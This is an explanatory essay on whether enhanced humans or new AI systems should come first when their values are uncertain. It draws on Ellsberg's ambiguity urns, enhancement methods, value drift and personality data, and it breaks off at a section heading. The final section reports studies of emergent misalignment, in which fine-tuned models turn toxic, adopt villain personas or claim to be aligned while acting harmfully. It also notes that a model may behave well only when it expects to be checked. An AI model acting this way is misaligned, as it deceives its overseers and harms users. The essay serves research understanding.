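# Choosing between enhanced humans and new AI systems when their values are uncertain

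## The choice and the kinds of uncertainty in it

Minds more capable than today's people could arrive by two routes. Scientists could enhance humans, either by raising people's intelligence through genetic, medical or electronic means or by running emulations (digital copies of particular human brains) on computers. Developers could also build new AI systems, which here means minds more capable than people that are trained or programmed rather than derived from a particular human brain. Whichever kind of mind came to hold most of the power would shape the future according to its values. Human values are flawed, but people have long experience of them. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI more capable than people, and its values could turn out much better or much worse than human ones. A decision maker has to choose between the routes without reliable probabilities for how either would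 turn out.

Whether a mind counts as an enhanced human or a new AI system depends on its origin. An emulation of a human brain counts as an enhanced human even though it is software, and an AI that borrows general principles from neuroscience counts as a new AI system however much it resembles a brain. In practice the line may blur. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected crude emulation to come before faithful emulation and to produce a distorted, only roughly human mind.

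### Two questions and four alternatives

A person can want one kind of mind to end up in charge and another to come first. Bostrom expected machines to overtake even enhanced people, because the physical limits of computing hardware are far above those of any biological brain. He still wanted smarter people first, so that they could engineer and oversee the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the opposite order in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He compared making a human brain superintelligent to scaling up a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought it would be easier to build the 747 and then have it upgrade the bird. Someone who wants humans to lead in the end could therefore still favor building AI first, if the AI were trustworthy enough to do the upgrading.

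There are four alternatives for whether to pursue human enhancement or AI more capable than people first. Under enhancement first, humans become smarter before anyone builds such AI, so somebody has to hold AI back for as long as the enhancement takes. Under AI first, developers go ahead without waiting for enhanced humans. A decision maker could also back both at once, in which case the order depends on which science advances faster. The last alternative is to pursue neither for now, which keeps today's humans in charge and the choice open, though dangers may accumulate in the meantime. Yudkowsky doubted that this could last forever, because he found it implausible that humanity would continue indefinitely without some mind exceeding the present upper bound on intelligence.

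Few actors can pick freely from all four. An AI company can stop its own work, but it cannot bring about enhancement first if its rivals carry on. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds that only money and physical limits constrain them. So if nobody coordinates, AI comes first. Holding AI back would probably take at least two governments acting together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a 2026 proposal of that kind, in which two countries move AI chips into licensed data centers that each side's auditors may inspect. The proposal's designers estimate that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips, though the monitoring technology would need another year or two of work. Enhancement can also be blocked, for example by the agencies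 that approve or refuse experiments on people. The "decision maker" in the rest of the argument is therefore best read as a government or group of governments able to influence both technologies. Smaller actors face the same question but have less influence over the outcome.

### How the question arose

Yudkowsky's comparison circulated as a draft in 2006 and appeared in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. He asked whether enhancement before AI was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid getting attached to an option that wasn't available. He was pessimistic that it was possible. He argued that a computer needs considerably more processing power than a brain to simulate every relevant detail of it, and that any scanner good enough to copy a brain would already have given researchers years of detailed pictures of neural circuitry. He thought somebody would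 very likely have built an AI before anyone could upload a person and sanely upgrade the copy.

Yudkowsky's doubts about whether enhancement was desirable depended on its strength. A drug that makes some people a little sharper does not produce anyone substantially smarter than Einstein, and the same effort might be better spent on finding a brilliant person who is already alive. Strong enhancement would have a larger effect but would also be more dangerous. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and a shift in the balance of neurotransmitters can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. An insane person much smarter than any human would be a global danger, not least because they might build an AI. Yudkowsky granted that a kind human already has all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply. But he countered that an AI could be designed for safety from the beginning, with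 precautions and safety margins that the brain never evolved.

He wrote that he was not strongly confident that safe AI was easier or less dangerous than human enhancement, and that he might switch jobs if a good enough enhancement technique turned up. He relied most on an argument about timing. If researchers neglect AI safety in the hope that enhanced humans will handle it better, and AI arrives first, the plan fails catastrophically. Little is lost by working on AI safety if enhancement arrives first.

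Bostrom approached the question through differential technological development, the idea that humanity should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The passage headed "Preferred order of arrival" in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares superintelligence with other dangerous technologies such as advanced nanotechnology, though readers now easily take the heading to refer to the choice between humans and machines. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come first because it would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce those of superintelligence. Yudkowsky had compared the two in the same way in 2008 and reached the same conclusion.

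The test gives no such clear answer for enhanced humans and new AI systems, because smarter people might well make AI safer, and a safe AI might well make enhancement safer. A few pages later in the book, Bostrom noted that better human thinking would speed up both AI and the work of controlling it. In The Conversation that September, he favored enhancement, calling it perhaps the most attractive path even if it brought machine intelligence somewhat sooner. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, expected cognitive enhancement to do harm on balance, largely because Yudkowsky had argued that economic growth raises the risk from AI. Bostrom was less sure about emulations. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant pages, gives his view that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the effect on total risk is unclear once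 a second transition, from emulations to AI, is included.

Yudkowsky later came to favor human enhancement, at least as the more desirable option. In 2023, a day after *Time* magazine published his call for a moratorium on AI training, he told an interviewer that a sane planet would shut AI development down and work on enhancing human intelligence. He thought making people smarter had a chance of going right, but making an extremely smart AI had no realistic chance. A later interview from The Trajectory is titled *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

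His view of AI had changed much more than his view of enhancement. In 2008 he pictured an AI whose builders understood it and had shaped it to be safe. By 2023 the leading systems came from training networks to predict human text, and he expected such training to produce something alien that had learned to imitate people. His view of a halt had also changed. In 2008 he wrote that halting a technology tends to require unanimous cooperation, which he called impossible, but in 2023 he was asking for a halt anyway. He still worried about time, and doubted that genetically engineered humans would be ready soon enough. He also regarded emulations as "quite dangerous" in their own right and listed enhancement among several desperate measures. His preference for enhancement therefore depends on somebody delaying AI, and Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) includes the same condition when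 reporting that preference. If nobody delays AI, the timing argument of 2008 still applies.

### Ellsberg's urns

Yudkowsky's earlier and later verdicts both depend on how likely each kind of mind is to turn out well, and nobody can look up those probabilities. Decision theorists call uncertainty "risk" when the decision maker knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as with a fair roulette wheel, and "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown or known only within a range.

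People have long disputed whether the difference should matter to a rational person. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a set of axioms for reasonable preferences. Anyone who obeys them behaves as if they assigned a single probability to every event and maximized expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On Savage's account, ambiguity makes no difference to choice, because every uncertainty is represented by a probability. Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategic analyst at the RAND Corporation, looked for cases in which thoughtful people would refuse to follow the axioms. His best-known examples, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), use urns of colored balls.

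In the simpler example there are two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. A person chooses which urn to draw from and can win $100 by drawing a red ball. Then the person chooses again, this time with the prize for drawing a black ball. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred Urn II both times.

No single probability is consistent with both choices. Let *p* be the chance of drawing red from Urn I, so the chance of black is 1 − *p*. Preferring Urn II when red wins implies that *p* is below ½, but preferring it when black wins implies that 1 − *p* is below ½, so *p* is above ½. The person acts as though red and black each had less than a 50% chance, although the urn contains only those two colors.

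Ellsberg put the bets as hypothetical questions to seminar audiences in 1959 and 1960, gave people time to think, and told them which axioms their answers broke. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Others knowingly broke them and stood by their choices, including Savage when Ellsberg tested him. This was an informal poll of experts with no money at stake, so it cannot establish how common the pattern is among people at large, but it makes the pattern hard to dismiss as a careless mistake. Ellsberg described such people as acting conservatively, because they choose as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they don't expect it to happen.

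This attitude is called ambiguity aversion. It is a preference, other things equal, for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Ellsberg never argued that rational people must have it. A minority chose Urn I both times, which violates Savage's axioms just as much, and he considered those people no less reasonable than the majority.

The odds are uncertain for new AI systems, as they are for Urn I, but they are also uncertain for enhanced humans, which makes enhancement different from Urn II. Nobody has yet produced a person far beyond the present human range, though the uncertainty about enhancement may fall within narrower limits. The urns also pay the same two prizes, $100 or nothing, whereas the best and worst results of AI may lie much further apart than those of enhancement.

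### Wide spread and unknown odds

Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their mean under a single probability distribution. It is the average squared distance from the mean, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the outcomes.

Variance and ambiguity are different, though people often confuse them, and Ellsberg's urns show the difference. A bet that pays $100 with probability *p* has a variance of 10,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*). For Urn II, where *p* is ½, the variance is 2,500 and the standard deviation is $50. If Urn I held 90 red balls, a bet on red would have a variance of only 900 and a standard deviation of $30. Variance is highest when *p* is ½, so no mixture of balls in Urn I could give a wider spread of outcomes than Urn II. A wider spread therefore cannot be the reason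 people avoid Urn I.

Ambiguity and spread can also occur separately in AI systems. Suppose one system would produce an outcome worth either +100 or −100, and its developers know that the chances are even. Its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 100, so the spread is very wide, but there is no ambiguity because the odds are known. Suppose a second system would produce an outcome worth either 9 or 11, and nobody has any idea of the odds. Its average could be anywhere from 9 to 11, but its standard deviation cannot exceed 1. Ambiguity aversion is a reason to mark down only the second system, even though the first is the one that could lead to disaster.

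New AI systems probably combine a wide spread with unknown odds, which makes the two easy to confuse, but they call for different responses. Evidence reduces ambiguity. For example, we could learn a good deal about the contents of Urn I from a few dozen draws, replacing the ball each time. We would learn nothing from drawing from Urn II, because its odds are already known, and the only way to narrow the spread is to change the bet. For an AI system, that would mean changing its design or limiting what it can do.

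### The set of priors

Ambiguity is seldom total. In Ellsberg's second example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The chance of red is ⅓. The chances of black and yellow add up to ⅔, but either could be as low as 0 or as high as ⅔. Each possible mixture gives a probability for every color, and such an assignment of probabilities is called a prior. The set of priors contains every prior that a decision maker regards as reasonable given the evidence. Here it has 61 members, one for each number of black balls from 0 to 60.

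Ellsberg offered two pairs of bets on this urn, again for $100.

| Pair | The bet wins on | Chance of winning across the set of priors |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | ⅓ |
| First | Black | 0 to ⅔ |
| Second | Red or yellow | ⅓ to 1 |
| Second | Black or yellow | ⅔ |

The most common choice in each pair was the bet with a known chance of winning, which was red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Savage's axioms rule out this combination. A yellow ball loses both bets in the first pair and wins both in the second, so it should not affect the preference within either pair. Anyone who prefers red to black should therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Ellsberg's subjects had a reason to switch that the axioms don't allow, which is that adding yellow makes the chance of winning known for the bet on black and unknown for the bet on red.

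A follower of Savage would reduce the set to a single prior by giving each mixture a weight and averaging. With equal weights, every color has probability ⅓ and the bets within each pair have equal expected value. Keeping the whole set reflects how little the person knows, but it gives some options a range of expected values, so the person needs another rule to compare ranges.

Two people who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about whether to choose enhanced humans or new AI systems. Suppose for simplicity that each option can only go well or badly, and that the evidence supports a chance of going well of 45% to 55% for enhanced humans and 20% to 90% for new AI systems (these figures are invented for illustration). A prior is then a pair of numbers, one from each range. Someone who goes by the midpoints will lean toward AI, by 55% to 50%, while someone who goes by the low ends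 will lean toward enhancement, by 45% to 20%.

The set need not contain every pair. If both kinds of mind depend on sound institutions to go well, weak institutions would lower both numbers, so a pair such as 45% for humans and 90% for AI might be unreasonable. The ends of the ranges also need to be justified, because a cautious rule will depend heavily on whether the AI range stops at 20% or extends to zero, and anyone can make a favored option look safe by making its range too narrow. How narrow the human range may be depends on how much of a person's values would survive enhancement.

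## Estimating what enhanced humans would value

People usually expect the values of enhanced humans to fall within a narrower range than those of new AI systems, because enhanced humans would start out as people. How strongly this starting point constrains their values depends on the method, since some methods leave the brain almost as it was and others rebuild it from a scan. It also depends on later value drift, which is change in what an agent cares about as it is modified, gains power or reflects. An enhanced person might go through all three.

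### What each method changes

Embryo selection changes the least. A clinic tests several embryos from the same parents and implants the one with the highest polygenic score. The score is a sum over many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with the trait in large samples of people. The couple could have had the same child by chance, so the range of plausible values is the range for people in general. The gain is modest because the clinic can only choose among the embryos the couple produces.

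Germline editing would change the genome of the cell from which a baby grows. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence enhancement, expects germline methods to be the ones that succeed. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), posted under the name tsvibt, he estimates their effect using existing polygenic scores, which explain at least 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. Someone whose genome scores ten standard deviations above average should then have an IQ about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average.

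Such a child would be far more unusual in polygenic score than in IQ. The child's IQ would be 3.3 standard deviations above average, a level reached by about one person in 2,000, or millions of people alive today. But the child's polygenic score would be ten standard deviations above average. Nobody alive is close to that, since even a score six standard deviations above average occurs in only about one in a billion people.

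The distance on the score matters because variants that affect intelligence may also affect personality. Geneticists measure this overlap with the genetic correlation. Suppose a personality trait has a correlation of *c* with the polygenic score and the relationship stays linear. Raising the score by ten standard deviations then moves the trait by 10*c* standard deviations. An invented correlation of 0.05 would account for only 0.25% of the ordinary variation in the trait, too little to notice in daily life, but it would shift the average edited child by half a standard deviation. Designers could cancel the shift by also selecting on the personality trait, provided somebody had measured it.

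There is a reasonable reply to this worry, though it assumes that genetic variants act independently. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and each person has an even chance of carrying the favorable version of each. The average person carries 5,000 favorable versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Benson-Tilsen's eventual goal is people seven standard deviations above average, who would carry 5,350. Someone five standard deviations above average already carries 5,250, and it would be odd if another hundred common variants produced a disordered mind. But nobody can check whether variants act independently at seven standard deviations, a level that would occur naturally about once in a trillion births.

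An advantage of changing adult brains is that others can compare the person's character before and after. Gene editing would insert favorable variants into an adult's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates a maximum gain of two or three standard deviations, because many cells would not receive the edits and many of the relevant genes have their effects before adulthood. He also considers signaling molecules that might restore a child's capacity to learn, but has no idea what harm they might do. People who regain a child's ability to learn language may also become able to change what they care about.

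Brain implants would add connections, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that linking a brain to a computer would help much, because nobody knows how to write software that does useful work for neurons. He has more hope for linking distant regions of one brain, or two people's brains. He thinks a large effect would probably take more than a million connections. Present implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. A person with a few thousand extra connections would probably remain recognizably the same person, but two people who shared millions might not have separate values.

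Emulation would produce the minds least like any that people have observed, especially once researchers start to improve the software. Benson-Tilsen rates the potential for value drift much higher for emulation than for the other methods. His reasons are that scientists understand little about the processes in a neuron that take longer than about five seconds, though thinking depends on them, and that the structures beneath the cortex, which matter most for values, are more varied than the cortex and harder to model. Engineers would fill the gaps in this knowledge with whatever made the simulation work, and the resulting mind could reason well but have the wrong values.

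| Method | What changes | Distance from observed minds | Plausible range of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Which embryo becomes a child | None | Ordinary human range |
| Germline editing | Many variants, from conception | Small on IQ at first, very large on the polygenic score | Somewhat wider |
| Adult gene editing and signaling molecules | Activity of mature brain cells | Small for editing, unknown for signaling molecules | Somewhat wider to wide |
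| Brain implants | Connections within or between brains | Grows with the number of connections | Somewhat wider to wide |
| Emulation | The whole physical basis of the mind | Very large | Widest |

The last column contains judgments about the evidence rather than measurements. It still rules out using a single range for all "enhanced humans", because a child from embryo selection and an upgraded emulation have little in common except their human origin.

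### The claim that humans come "pre-aligned"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that enhanced people would pose no major alignment problem. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humans, unlike AIs, come "pre-aligned". They say the smartest people alive have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and modestly smarter people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions.

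The claim is about "modestly" enhanced humans. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, smart enough to notice when they are fooling themselves. These researchers would work out how to build a trustworthy superintelligence without becoming one, so they would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger. The claim therefore applies much better to edited children and adults than to heavily upgraded emulations.

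Yudkowsky and Soares expect the remaining problems to be tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Even under these conditions, Yudkowsky and Soares call it entirely reasonable to worry about a grab for power. Another page on the site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people seem to have a chance of telling who is actually kind from who is somewhat sociopathic.

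These conditions are harder to meet for some methods than for others. Adults can show that they are altruistic before they are enhanced, but an embryo has no record of conduct. With germline editing, the institution can only choose among people who grew up enhanced, and those it rejects stay enhanced. The institution also would not control who receives enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it to morally good people looks largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Even if the institution chose its team carefully, there could then be many other enhanced people whom nobody had vetted.

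### Benson-Tilsen's case against his own work

Benson-Tilsen supports enhancement, and he wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to look for reasons to change his mind. He does not believe many of the reasons as he presents them, though some make him hesitate.

Societies have learned to teach values to ordinary people, to notice when they lie or overestimate themselves, and to punish them when they do harm. Those methods might work less well on enhanced people, whose abilities are far outside the usual range. The first users may also be unrepresentative, because if enhancement is controversial, the people who choose it for themselves or their children will tend to be those who ignore objections. A child could inherit or absorb that attitude. Persecution could make enhanced people antisocial, and always being the smartest person present could make them overconfident about when to break rules. If the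 first generation is close-knit, its members might all make the same mistake.

He also worries that people would become more capable without becoming wiser. Researchers can only raise what they can measure, and they measure IQ. He compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if they also gained an adult's self-control, but strength alone would be disastrous.

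Good values might not be enough either, and a decision maker who correctly estimates what enhanced people value could still be wrong about what they would bring about. Enhanced people would be drawn to money, status and interesting problems, as other people are, and many of these incentives lead to building more powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen suggests that extra brainpower would help that work more than it would help AI safety research, which offers fewer informative experiments and depends more on patience and humility. It might help regulation least, because regulation needs time and persuasion more than new ideas.

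Benson-Tilsen's case in favor, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, begins with a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make the world safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it probably helps. The test helps counter reflexive attachment to the status quo, but it supports a small increase better than a large one. In the later essay, he raises the counterargument that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change in either direction could disrupt them.

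He also addresses character more directly, arguing that judgment and wisdom are difficult mental work, so smarter people might become better at them, and that even values depend on understanding. He adds that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, just as surgery takes more knowledge than stabbing. Finally, he argues that if enhancement is widely available, the majority will also gain ability and can still restrain any dangerous minority. This last argument seems the most solid because it does not require anyone's character to improve, but it fails if a small group gets far ahead before the rest catch up.

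### Power and selfishness

A person who lives among equals has reasons besides kindness to stay considerate, because others can refuse to cooperate, expose wrongdoing or retaliate. Someone much more capable than everyone else, or in charge of the first emulations, might lose those reasons, so their earlier good conduct would be poor evidence of what they would do next.

People also want some things for themselves, such as their own survival, comfort or the success of their own copies. These wishes do limited harm while everyone's means are limited, but a person who controlled a planet's resources could pursue them at everyone else's expense. Reflection might not prevent this, because a very intelligent person could think carefully about ethics and conclude that selfishness is justified.

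Choosing the first candidates well would reduce the danger, but people would dispute which traits to select for. A panel that looked for skill in philosophy would probably select a far higher proportion of atheists than the general population has, and religious people could fairly object that the candidates did not represent them. Dividing power among many enhanced people with different outlooks seems safer than trusting any test of character, because each of them would still face some of the outside pressure that ordinary people live under.

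### Why drift might not correct itself

Emulations raise a more general problem, because engineers could modify them repeatedly. To keep someone's values constant while raising their intelligence, the engineers would need a theory of what in the brain makes up those values, and nobody has one. Rules of thumb that work for ordinary minds may fail for unfamiliar ones, so each upgrade could change the person's values a little. The upgraded person would have no motive to change them back, because the new values would seem right to them. On this argument, engineers can either leave an emulation's intelligence almost unchanged or accept that its values will drift.

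How far their values would drift depends on whether anything pulls them back. Suppose each upgrade shifts a person's values by one unit in a random direction (the figures are again invented). After 25 upgrades, the typical distance from the starting point is the square root of 25, or 5 units. If every shift goes the same way, for example because engineers keep whatever makes the emulation more productive, the distance is 25 units. If the shifts are random but each upgrade also undoes a fifth of the existing deviation, the typical distance never exceeds about 1.7 units, however many upgrades follow.

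Defenders of emulation reply that human values have always changed, within lifetimes and over centuries, and that most people do not regard all of that change as a loss. They add that some drift might bring people closer to what they would want on reflection, and that a large and varied group could correct members whose values got worse. These replies show that drift can be harmless, but they give no reason to expect that it would be.

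A more practical reply is to run the first emulations without upgrading their intelligence. They could work faster than people and study how to preserve values before anyone attempted an upgrade. Because emulations are software, engineers could also do what biology does not allow: keep the original copy, give both versions the same dilemmas, and let unmodified people refuse any upgrade that changed the answers in a troubling way. Those people could correct changes that the upgraded person has no motive to correct. This would work less well as the gap in intelligence grew, because a much smarter emulation might predict which answers its examiners wanted. The slow enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for would also give others time to notice a change, but somebody must still have the power to stop the enhancement.

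### What the data show about intelligence and character

Nobody can study people far beyond the present range of human intelligence, but psychologists have studied how intelligence relates to character within it. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. *Of Anchors & Sails*, a 2023 book by the psychologists Stanek and Ones, treats a correlation of .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large. The book's main tables relate personality to general mental ability, after correcting for measurement error. Stanek and Ones (2023) compiled them from hundreds of earlier studies in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*.

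| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −.01 | 329,621 |
| Compassion | .26 | 357,568 |
| Lack of aggression | .00 | 23,318 |
| Machiavellianism | .01 | 3,247 |
| Narcissism | .03 | 8,609 |
| Tolerance | .22 | 18,214 |
| Dominance | .11 | 418,630 |
| Nontraditional attitudes | .19 | 41,833 |
| Modesty | −.13 | 18,561 |

Overall agreeableness, the tendency to get along with others, has almost no relation to intelligence. Smarter people tend to be somewhat more tolerant. They also tend to be slightly more dominant and less modest, and to care less about tradition, which fits Benson-Tilsen's concerns about rule-breaking and overconfidence. None of these correlations is large.

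The correlation between intelligence and compassion, which looks like the most encouraging result in the table, depends almost entirely on one study. When Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, removed Project Talent, the largest study in their database, the correlation fell from .26 to −.01. The remaining 16 studies included 3,021 people. The 90% confidence interval, which allows only for sampling error, was .25 to .27 with Project Talent and −.08 to .06 without it. The lower correlation is not necessarily the right one, because the remaining studies are small. But treating the first interval as the range of reasonable opinion would have been badly overconfident.

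Even with a correlation of .26 between intelligence and compassion, the standard deviation of compassion among people of equal intelligence would be about 97% of what it is in the whole population. A decision maker who enhanced people at random would therefore get kind and unkind people in nearly the usual proportions.

Intelligence also seems to have little relation to the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2013) found no consistent link across 48 samples. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), which combined 143 studies, found a correlation of −.075 between psychopathy and intelligence among 34,253 people. The correlations for Machiavellianism (.024, 1,901 people) and narcissism (.025, 2,634 people) were indistinguishable from zero. The small negative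 correlation for psychopathy came from its impulsive and criminal side, while the tendency to charm and manipulate others was unrelated to intelligence.

These studies count against the idea that high intelligence makes people ruthless. They also give no reason to think that enhancement would make manipulative people less manipulative, and a manipulator with 50 more IQ points could do more harm. The strength of the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy is uncertain. When Michels pooled the raw data from seven studies, with 966 people, the correlation was −.32, although most of the studies had separately found about −.1. Each study may have included too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship, or differences between the groups may have inflated the pooled correlation.

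Studies of behavior are a little more encouraging. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* summarizes an analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other over many rounds. Cooperation was 5–8% higher for each additional 100 points in a college's average SAT score. But cooperation serves a player's own interests in repeated games, because the other player can retaliate, and the smarter students may simply have understood this better. A person too powerful to fear retaliation would not have that reason to cooperate.

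In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) compared two unusually generous groups with 176 members of the general public. The groups were 65 people who had donated organs to strangers and 119 effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good. The effective altruists did better than the public on several reasoning tests, while the organ donors scored higher on empathy. On most laboratory measures, both reasoning and empathy were associated with more impartial or more effective giving. Outside the laboratory, the pattern was weaker and sometimes reversed. For example, effective altruists who were more willing to revise their opinions reported giving less money and time. So people can become generous in different ways, and better reasoning alone does not guarantee generosity. A past sacrifice, such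 as donating an organ, is also better evidence of altruism than a questionnaire, so an institution might look for such sacrifices when seeking the "visibly altruistic" candidates that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

### Where the data stop

Extending these correlations to enhanced people means assuming that the relationships stay linear beyond the first few standard deviations, where nobody has observed them. For someone seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a correlation of .26 predicts compassion 1.8 standard deviations above average. A correlation of −.08, the low end when Project Talent is excluded, predicts compassion 0.6 standard deviations below average. Michels tested for curves in the pooled psychopathy data and found that they hardly improved the fit, but the average IQ in that sample was 93.

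The cause of high intelligence might also matter. The people in these studies were born with their abilities and grew up with them, in families and schools that shaped how they thought and behaved. An adult who gains 30 IQ points from gene editing would not have grown up with that level of ability. We can't tell from these studies how such a person would change, and the studies don't cover anything like an implant or an emulation. The people studied also lived among rough equals, so their behavior doesn't show what anyone would do with unchecked power.

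Intelligence may not bring the kind of judgment that matters most here either. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the dangers of AI, and concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little connection with strategic competence. The evidence is weak, because many of those people may have considered the question and disagreed, or never come across it. But it is a reason not to assume that enhanced people would work on the problems their supporters have in mind.

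### Writing down a range

A decision maker still has to put numbers on all this, and can do so in four steps.

1. Specify the method, the size of the gain and who would receive it.
2. Estimate the chance that the future goes well if enhanced people keep ordinary human values (call it *a*) and the chance if their values drift substantially (*b*).
3. Set a range for *v*, the chance that their values stay within the ordinary human range. Start from the most similar people anyone has observed, and widen the range for gains beyond living examples, for altered wiring, and for changes that nobody could detect or reverse.
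4. Calculate *va* + (1 − *v*)*b* at both ends of the range.

For edited children with moderate gains, suppose *a* is 55%, *b* is 30% and *v* is between 60% and 100% (all figures are invented for illustration). The chance of going well then ranges from 45% (0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 30%) to 55%, which matches the illustrative range for enhanced humans. For upgraded emulations, *v* might be as low as 20%, which would widen the range to 35% to 55%.

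The Project Talent result suggests checking such a range by dropping the most influential piece of evidence and seeing whether the ends move. If they move a lot, the original range was too narrow. A range is also too narrow if it stays the same when the method changes from embryo selection to emulation, or when the gain grows from one standard deviation to seven. A low end that excludes a power grab is suspect too, because even Yudkowsky and Soares take that possibility seriously.

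The most common mistake may be to treat *a*, the chance of a good future under smarter people with the same values, as known. People have long experience of human values, but only among people with ordinary abilities, so *a* is uncertain. If *a* could be anything from 40% to 70%, the range for edited children widens from 45–55% to 36–70%.

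## Estimating what new AI systems would value

The estimated range of values for enhanced humans is based on people whom others have lived with and studied. Nobody has observed an AI that is more capable than people in every respect, so an estimate of its values has to extrapolate well beyond weaker systems.

### Why the odds are unknown

To build an AI, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repeating mathematical structure, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the numbers as it processes trillions of words. Kraus (2025) describes this process in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The finished numbers, called weights, determine what the system does. Developers do not write values into the system, and nobody can look at the weights and see what it values.

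Later training rewards some responses over others, and systems with many different values would earn the same rewards. A system might give honest answers because it values honesty, because honest answers score well, or because it expects somebody to check. Training cannot distinguish these motives unless it includes situations where they lead to different answers.

Researchers can start from billions of existing people when they estimate the values of a child born through embryo selection, but they have no superhuman AI systems to sample. Today's models are a poor substitute because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, so a hundred well-behaved models may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases.

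An AI system that behaves well might stop doing so as it becomes more capable or powerful. A model's tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company's assessment of dangers from its own models, lists this possibility among the report's limitations. Enhanced people might also change as they gain power, but historians can at least study how past rulers behaved.

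All of these make AI values ambiguous, and they would do so even if every AI turned out the same.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that training controls a model's values only loosely. A model is misaligned when it acts on goals or values that its developers did not intend. Betley and colleagues took language models, which are networks trained to predict text, and trained them further on computer code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also behaved in toxic ways when asked about unrelated subjects. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

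The effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational material. The educational version is the more informative comparison because the models still learned to produce flawed code, but the apparent reason for producing it was different, and they developed a different character.

Models may learn many characters from human writing, and further training may make one of them dominant. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Versions rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned other characters more often, including a "bad boy" persona and one called "AntiGPT".

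Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for these characters inside four open-weight models. They identified features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as sarcasm or manipulation. By adjusting individual features, they raised the rate of misaligned responses in well-behaved models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rate. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Models became misaligned when trained on instructions and responses derived from those documents, but not reliably when trained on the documents themselves.

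These results widen the range because a small amount of training can change conduct in areas that the developers never considered. They also narrow it a little, because the bad characters were recognizably human and the researchers could reverse the change once they knew where to look. Rewarding good conduct in a narrow area may also make a model better in general, though these experiments tested only the harmful direction.

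Asking a model about its values does not reliably reveal them. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on six kinds of harmful material, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but still identified as aligned AI systems.

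### Preferences measured by forced choice

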